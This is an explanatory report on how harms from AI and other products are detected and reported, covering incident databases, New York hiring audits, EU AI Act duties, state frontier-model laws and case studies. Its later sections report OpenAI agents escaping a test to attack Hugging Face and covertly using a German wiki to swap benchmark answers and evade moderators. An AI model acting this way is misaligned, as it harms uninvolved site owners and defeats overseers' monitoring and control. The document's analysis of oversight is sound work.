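Health agencies have collected reports of side effects for decades, but most cases never reach them. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% went unreported. At that rate, 60 reports represent about 1,000 cases. If every group under-reports equally, the groups can still be compared, but collecting enough reports takes longer. But if a news story raises the reporting rate from 6% to 12%, the number of reports doubles without any change in the drug.

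Drug reporting remains useful partly because a pill has a name, a batch number and a formula that stays the same for years, and because doctors can diagnose harms such as myocarditis. Manufacturers and health workers must also report some events, so the vaccine database doesn't depend entirely on volunteers. The government has separate records of how many people received each vaccine.

AI products usually lack a stable version, a known number of exposed people and a standard way to classify harms. A coding agent like Cursor's may change several times in a day. Usually only the company knows how many people use a chatbot, and nobody counts the people who receive letters written with it. There is no standard diagnosis for someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false belief.

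The person who knows most about an aviation mistake is often the one who made it, and may fear being punished for reporting it. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go straight to the regulator that could punish the sender, and NASA removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

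A clinic worker who has been sending the model's drafts without reading them has no comparable reason to come forward, and neither does an engineer who removed a safeguard too early. Near misses matter because there are many more of them than disasters, and a worker who catches a wrong dose just before sending the letter has found the same fault as one who catches it after sending it. An AI reporting scheme could copy the aviation rules for staff who use a system at work. Copying them for the public would be harder, because members of the public aren't trained, as pilots are, to recognise a near miss and have no licence at stake.

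People can also abuse an open reporting form. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. They also warn that people may not report if the form is too much work or they have never heard of it. Requiring proof would reduce abuse but make underreporting worse.

### Incident databases

Incident databases can record a harm even if the affected person never reports it. The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects submitted accounts of harm involving AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related news headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues describe the contents of both as mostly discrete news events, which often involve misuse and can concern any AI system. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk.

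Entry 1075 in the AI Incident Database concerns police in New Orleans who used facial-recognition software that the city had banned. It records a decision by the police, so it would belong in the database even if the software had identified every face correctly. An entry like this can help a city council learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but not estimate how often the software makes mistakes.

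Counting entries won't produce that estimate either, because journalists choose what to cover. Suppose that in one year AI tools wrongly stop 1,000 people's benefits and cause 50 wrongful arrests. If newspapers report 1% of the benefit cases and 40% of the arrests, the database will contain 10 benefit cases and 20 arrests, and the rarer harm will look twice as common. If interest in AI doubles the coverage the next year, both numbers will double even if the harm stays the same. A harm that nobody connects with an AI system, such as the patient's wrong dose, won't appear.

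These databases can show that a type of failure has happened at least once, which is enough to justify testing for it. To calculate a failure rate, an investigator also needs to know how many times people used the system, which news stories seldom include.

### Research without the company's help

Outside researchers can collect their own data instead of waiting for reports. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension, RegretsReporter, and flag YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. YouTube's engineers would have seen only that people watched these videos. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's own recommendations led to a disproportionate share of them, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English.

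People who volunteer for a study of regretted videos may regret more videos than most viewers do, so the results are weak evidence about the average user. The comparison between recommended videos and others is more reliable because the same people flagged both. YouTube commented publicly on the study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response. FairFare, which collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, had a clearer effect. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and the statistics also contributed to legislation.

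Projects like these can run without permission but not without money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as a check on Uber, no longer exists. Foundations pay for much of this work, and a grant may end long before a slow harm becomes visible.

### New York City's hiring audits

A law can require companies to let outsiders audit their systems. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

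The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results, and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage job applications.

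This gap doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. Some of that software doesn't score candidates, and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. So when an outsider finds no audit, the employer may have no such tool, may think the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law. Earlier researchers called this ambiguity "null compliance".

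New York City's law on AI in hiring defines auditor independence strictly. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer hires the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of suitable ones. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who marked tools as having "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

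Access to data was a larger problem. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and the pool may include few or no applicants to the company that publishes the audit. Because employers set their own cut-off scores, a tool might treat men and women alike at a firm that advances half its applicants and very differently at one that advances the top 5%. Another 16% used test data. In some cases this meant randomly generated scores, which will be about equal across groups however the tool treats real people.

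Most applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked these details for some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 in 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool had advanced all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of people with missing details, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that these people are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that the group had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

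Even without that adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law revealed some possible discrimination. Following it up was difficult because some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024.

### Who checks that the audits happen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of that review, reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and that three-quarters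 of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They said the counts differed because the department's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. No court has tested the 17 potential violations, but a gap that large suggests that the first check was superficial.

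A system that relies on complaints also places a heavy burden on job applicants. A rejected candidate may have received a notice that software would score her, but she doesn't know how it scored anyone else, so she has little reason to suspect bias and no evidence to show an official. The department could find missing or defective audits without her help by checking employers' websites, as Gerchick's group did.

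The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained staff. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm briefing, from WilmerHale, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases.

The same briefing describes a September 2026 settlement in which the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. DoorDash must also support a platform where workers can send trip details directly to the department, whose analysts will look for further violations. This resembles the scheme that Dai and colleagues propose, in which an administrator can demand records and impose penalties. Delivery workers are well placed to use it because each knows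 how far they rode and what they were paid.

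## What does the law require to be monitored and reported?

DoorDash's delivery workers will be able to take their evidence to an agency with the power to investigate, but few other people harmed by a learning system can. The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to change that. It requires companies to monitor certain systems after selling them and to report serious harm to a public authority. The EU has since postponed many of these duties, so much of this section describes rules that do not yet apply.

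### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses that the act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and dispatching ambulances. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Video recommenders, coding assistants and companion chatbots normally belong to neither group, so these duties would not cover most of the products that companies train on users' reactions.

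Suppose a company sells employers software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the software to log events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after a year may find that the logs no longer exist. The logs also can't show how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

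Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it, override its output and stop it. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, given that even doctors trained to use AI were prone to the bias.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to monitor the software according to the provider's instructions. An employer that has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. This duty could bring out evidence that only the employer has, such as signs that managers have stopped reading applications.

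Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. This would likely cover a lender whose model learns only from the customers it approved. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that engineers retrain by hand for each release and that stays fixed in between, although the loop works the same way. The rule also covers only biased outputs, so it might not apply to predictions that are accurate but harmful, like those of the hypothetical radiotherapy model.

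A company may need data on its customers' ethnicity or health to find a biased feedback loop, but EU privacy law usually prevents it from using such data. A 2026 amendment, Article 4a, lets providers and deployers use it when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For most systems, Article 4a permits this use but does not require it.

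Finally, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and review evidence throughout the product's life, according to a plan, to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. Those requirements include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so checking accuracy alone isn't enough, but the provider largely chooses what to measure. Lawmakers originally wanted one compulsory template for the monitoring plan but dropped it to give companies more flexibility, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

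### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, a page of the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the act, gives the deadlines for reporting these incidents.

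| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| A disruption of critical infrastructure as defined above, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

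Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an ambulance service's dispatch software puts an urgent call at the back of the queue, and the caller dies that day. The service discovers the mistake on 4 March and tells the software's provider. The provider has ten days to report the death to the national authority, counted from when either it or the deployer (here, the ambulance service) became aware of the incident, so the deadline is 14 March. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

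Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the software in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A system that retrained every night would automatically destroy evidence of the cause unless the provider kept a copy of each version.

The weak point of the timetable is its starting date. An event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. If the ambulance service knows that the caller died but blames heavy traffic, then arguably nobody is aware of a serious incident and no deadline is running. The monitoring required by Article 72 might lead the provider to suspect its software. But a provider that measures only how quickly the software answers can report nothing without missing a deadline.

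The definition also requires actual harm. If a dispatcher had noticed the mistake before it caused harm, it would not have counted as a serious incident. Article 20 separately requires a provider that learns of a risk to investigate and inform the authorities.

Many of the terms are vague. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes broad industry criticism of the definition, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how companies could apply the seriousness threshold consistently. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 but published a draft that September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for authorities as the first aim of reporting. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant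 drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the guidance still appears to be a draft.

### One system and one event

One objection to the draft guidance is that it assumes a single system causing a single event, while some harms come from several systems at once. Suppose six employers use six different screening tools, each of which passes 60% of applicants in general but only 50% of those over 55. The impact ratio for each tool is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, which is above the usual 0.8 threshold. If the tools' decisions are independent, an ordinary applicant has a 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, chance of rejection by all six employers. For an older applicant, the chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Older applicants are therefore nearly four times as likely to get no interview, yet each provider sees only a modest gap in its own tool.

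A harm that builds up slowly causes a similar difficulty. If a scoring system pushes a district into debt over three years, there is no obvious day on which anyone "becomes aware" of the harm.

The act partly covers such cases. The definition includes indirect harm, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. An authority that received reports from all six providers might combine them. But none of the providers would have a clear reason to send one, so the objection seems right about reporting and somewhat weaker about monitoring.

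### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, so the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 15, 20 and 26. The Omnibus didn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73, and the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, therefore treats both articles as already binding on providers of AI in many regulated products. Before the amendment, those providers would have had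 until August 2027, so on this reading the Omnibus gave them a year less to comply, although it was meant to give companies more time.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which defines what counts as high-risk. Under Article 111(2), the act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale in December 2026 will have reached the market before those dates. Articles 72 and 73 therefore formally apply but probably bind nobody at that point, although a court or the Commission could take a different view.

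| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, oversight, feedback loops and deployers' monitoring (Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not yet in application |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally in application, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules start |
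| Incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Providers of those models | In application since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The exemption for older systems could outlast the delay. If a provider sells one unit of a hiring tool before December 2027, it may keep selling the same type without new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rule fits learning systems badly because retraining can greatly change a system's behaviour without changing its design in the ordinary sense.

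### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can. The act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

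The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. Its reporting deadlines match those of Article 73 for critical infrastructure, deaths and most other harms. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. Signatories also agree to look for incidents beyond their own logs, for example in police and media reports, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them.

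The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

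The act's wording partly supports their doubt. The four harms in Article 3(49) don't include a cyberattack as such. An attack that seriously damages property would count, but one in which a model enters another company's servers and only reads some files might not. The Code of Practice would cover the second attack if it were serious enough, but only for companies that have signed the Code.

The act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Suppose a company starts selling a model in March. If the model escaped from a test in February, the company can argue that the act didn't apply yet. It couldn't use this exclusion for an escape in April, even though the victim would suffer the same damage. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* cites experts who think that the act doesn't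 cover the summer's test incidents, and a Commission official who thinks that it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but hasn't found a breach. Article 2(6), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company might try to stretch this exemption to cover an internal model that it never intends to sell.

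This doubt had practical consequences in a later case. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Euractiv article, reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the lack of a formal report as a failure to follow the rules, but adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

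### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but some states have passed their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover frontier models, which they define as those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
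| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | A closely similar list of incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publicity | Individual reports stay confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly report by the office |
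| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

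The Hugging Face attack would be a borderline case. No injuries were reported, so only the deception clause could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely evaded it, and whether a test of hacking skill is a test designed to provoke deception. These laws cover disasters, rather than ordinary harms that affect many people, so a chatbot that flattered thousands of users into bad decisions would almost certainly not count, and neither would a biased hiring tool.

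Congress is considering wider rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would combine incident reports with independent audits and ongoing assessments of advanced developers (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

### What reports on devices and vehicles have revealed

Two older American regimes give some idea of how compulsory reporting works. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must separately report deaths, so the FDA doesn't depend on manufacturers alone. The FDA publishes most of the reports.

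Even so, manufacturers often miss the deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived on time, and 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many of the remaining reports had missing or invalid dates.

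Reports about AI devices also often lack the information needed to tell whether the AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use machine learning. They judged that 108 of the reports, about a quarter, described problems that might have involved the AI. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell. A nurse can report that a monitor gave a wrong reading, but she usually can't know whether the sensor, the software or a recent update caused it. The forms were designed for hardware, and an AI incident form that left out the model version would also make the cause hard to identify.

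Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four such reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. An engineer who read the four reports together could see what the crashes had in common, even though four crashes in such a large fleet would not stand out in most statistics.

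The number of reports is much less useful. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using such figures to compare manufacturers. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some competitors learn of a crash only if the owner complains. The order also doesn't collect the number of miles driven with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports.

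Tesla's own data also has large gaps. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18% of crashes recorded by American police set off an airbag. If that share held for Autopilot, Tesla would be automatically notified of fewer than one in five Autopilot crashes.

### Compulsion and its limits

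Under a legal duty to report, unlike a voluntary scheme, a company can be penalized for withholding information. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2024 over crash reports that left out important facts. A mandatory report also goes to an authority outside the company, so the decision about how to respond no longer rests only with managers whose launch might be delayed.

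The authority can then demand more evidence and order a correction. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office directly supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access to such a system, require the company to keep data, inspect the company's EU offices, and restrict or recall the system. It can fine a company that doesn't comply, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company does. The outside researchers who studied YouTube and New York's hiring tools had none of these powers.

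The same powers may discourage companies from reporting problems. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators could observe. This is a good reason to treat a promptly reported fault more leniently than a concealed one, much as American aviation rules do for pilots, but a weaker reason to leave reporting voluntary. A company that would hide a fault from a regulator with the power to penalise it would have little reason to volunteer the fault to a regulator without that power.

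A harder problem is that companies can report only the incidents they know about. Suppose two providers each have 20 serious incidents in a year and report every one they detect. One monitors carefully and reports 15, while the other monitors carelessly and reports three. Both have obeyed the reporting rule, but the careless provider has the better public record. An authority could correct for this only by checking how providers monitor their systems, so the monitoring requirements in Article 72 may matter more than the reporting deadlines in Article 73.

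A company can miss an incident even when it has every reason to watch closely. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* (2026), OpenAI learned of its models' attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so a deadline that began with OpenAI's own discovery would not have started until then. European privacy law partly addresses this problem by also requiring the victim to report. A company that suffers a breach of personal data must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

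The AI laws also let other people report some problems. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority under Article 85, and California's emergency office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as developers. But complainants have to know that an AI system was involved, and the patient whose letter gave the wrong dose didn't know that.

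## Who noticed the harm first in documented cases?

Unlike the clinic's patient, people in four well-documented cases connected a problem to a particular system. This took from a few weeks to several years, and the people who noticed usually couldn't fix the problem themselves.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chance of survival. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to many American hospitals, offers them a proprietary model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had published much evidence on how well it worked.

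*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results for an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
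|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected only 33% of the sepsis cases, yet it triggered alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients for each one who had or later developed sepsis. If they had re-examined patients each time their score crossed the threshold, they would have needed 109 examinations to find one case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

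Timing explains part of the gap between the two sets of figures. When the Michigan group also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then a doctor may already have ordered antibiotics, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A model can therefore score well by detecting that a doctor has noticed the sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor.

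Wong and colleagues didn't measure how many patients the model harmed, and doctors were treating many of the patients it missed. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so its alerts could have helped some of them.

Epic disputed the study and said that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. Each hospital could change the threshold or turn the alerts off, but only Epic could redesign the model. In October 2022, about 15 months after the study appeared, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

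In a further study from Michigan, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a common first test for sepsis, were no better than chance. They used records from 2018 to 2020, so the study strengthens the criticism of the original model but doesn't test the new one. A hospital that trains its own version has to check that version itself, but many hospitals don't check how accurate their models are on local patients.

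### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who don't. From August 2025 the cameras recorded Waymo's driverless taxis driving past stopped buses, and by 20 November the district had counted 19 violations. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

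Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it wouldn't reflect the school bus violations in Austin, because the cars there hadn't hit anyone. Waymo probably had recordings of every violation, since its cars have cameras, but the school district had a program specifically to detect cars that passed buses.

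The district told Waymo that five of the violations had occurred in November, after the company said it had updated the software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and the district had no authority to order it to stop.

NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had finished installing by 17 November.

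The bus cameras kept recording violations after the recall, and by late January 2026 the total was above 20. An official in the district's police department pointed out that about 98% of drivers ticketed once for passing a bus don't get a second ticket. He concluded that Waymo's software, unlike those drivers, apparently wasn't learning.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, began its own inquiry that month. Its preliminary report describes a violation on 12 January that new driving software alone might not have prevented. The car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

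Austin had an unusually good way to check each repair, because the cameras that caught the first violation were still running after every update and Waymo didn't control them. Without those cameras, the recall would have appeared to have solved the problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. In 2013 it introduced a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score, based on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, and payments could stop during the check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

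As in predictive policing, stricter checks on foreign parents would uncover more of their mistakes, and the records of those mistakes could raise other foreign parents' scores. The tax authority could then see each mistake as proof that the selection worked.

But the model only chose whom to check, and much of the damage came from what officials did next. If a parent couldn't document part of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019. The best-known group of victims came under scrutiny another way, when a fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to its customers. An accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into this process, but the process would still have been unfair.

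The parents noticed first because they received the demands, but they couldn't see how many others were in the same position. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from the Eindhoven agency from 2014, could compare their files. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that the authority had treated 232 of these families unfairly. From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein, together with a few members of parliament, uncovered the wider pattern.

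Almost none of these people could have found the nationality input by themselves. The Dutch data protection authority found it because it could demand internal documents. In July 2020, about seven years after the model was introduced, it ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

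The data protection authority found that the tax authority had removed nationality from the model in 2018. Verifying that an input was removed is much easier than checking whether the state has repaired the harm to families who lost their homes or savings, and the compensation scheme has been slow.

### OpenAI's agents and a German wiki

The agents in the fourth case were in training or evaluation, so customers were not using them. Most of the people they affected ran websites unconnected to OpenAI.

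In May 2026 a group of these agents began writing on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their task as a kind of web research benchmark. The agents used the site as a message board to swap answers and tips. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

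Published counts of the agents' edits range from 15,000 to almost 20,000, largely because people counted different things. The best figure for the German site, DseWiki, is about 17,000. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers who investigated found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. The Indian Express (2026) gives the 18,000 figure for DseWiki alone. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, gives the number as "nearly 20,000".

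In the wiki incident, the site's volunteer moderators noticed first. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the agents' first successful edit to 24 May, and Outlook Business quotes a message of 19 June in which an agent warned the others that someone was deleting pages, so the moderators had noticed within 26 days. They could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents from making new ones. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the moderators' work in June, although it also says that nobody noticed until late August. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, went looking for signs of unauthorised agents and connected the pages with OpenAI.

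On 5 September, a day after Reuters first reported this, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several websites and acknowledged that it hadn't told the public. It did not say when it had found out.

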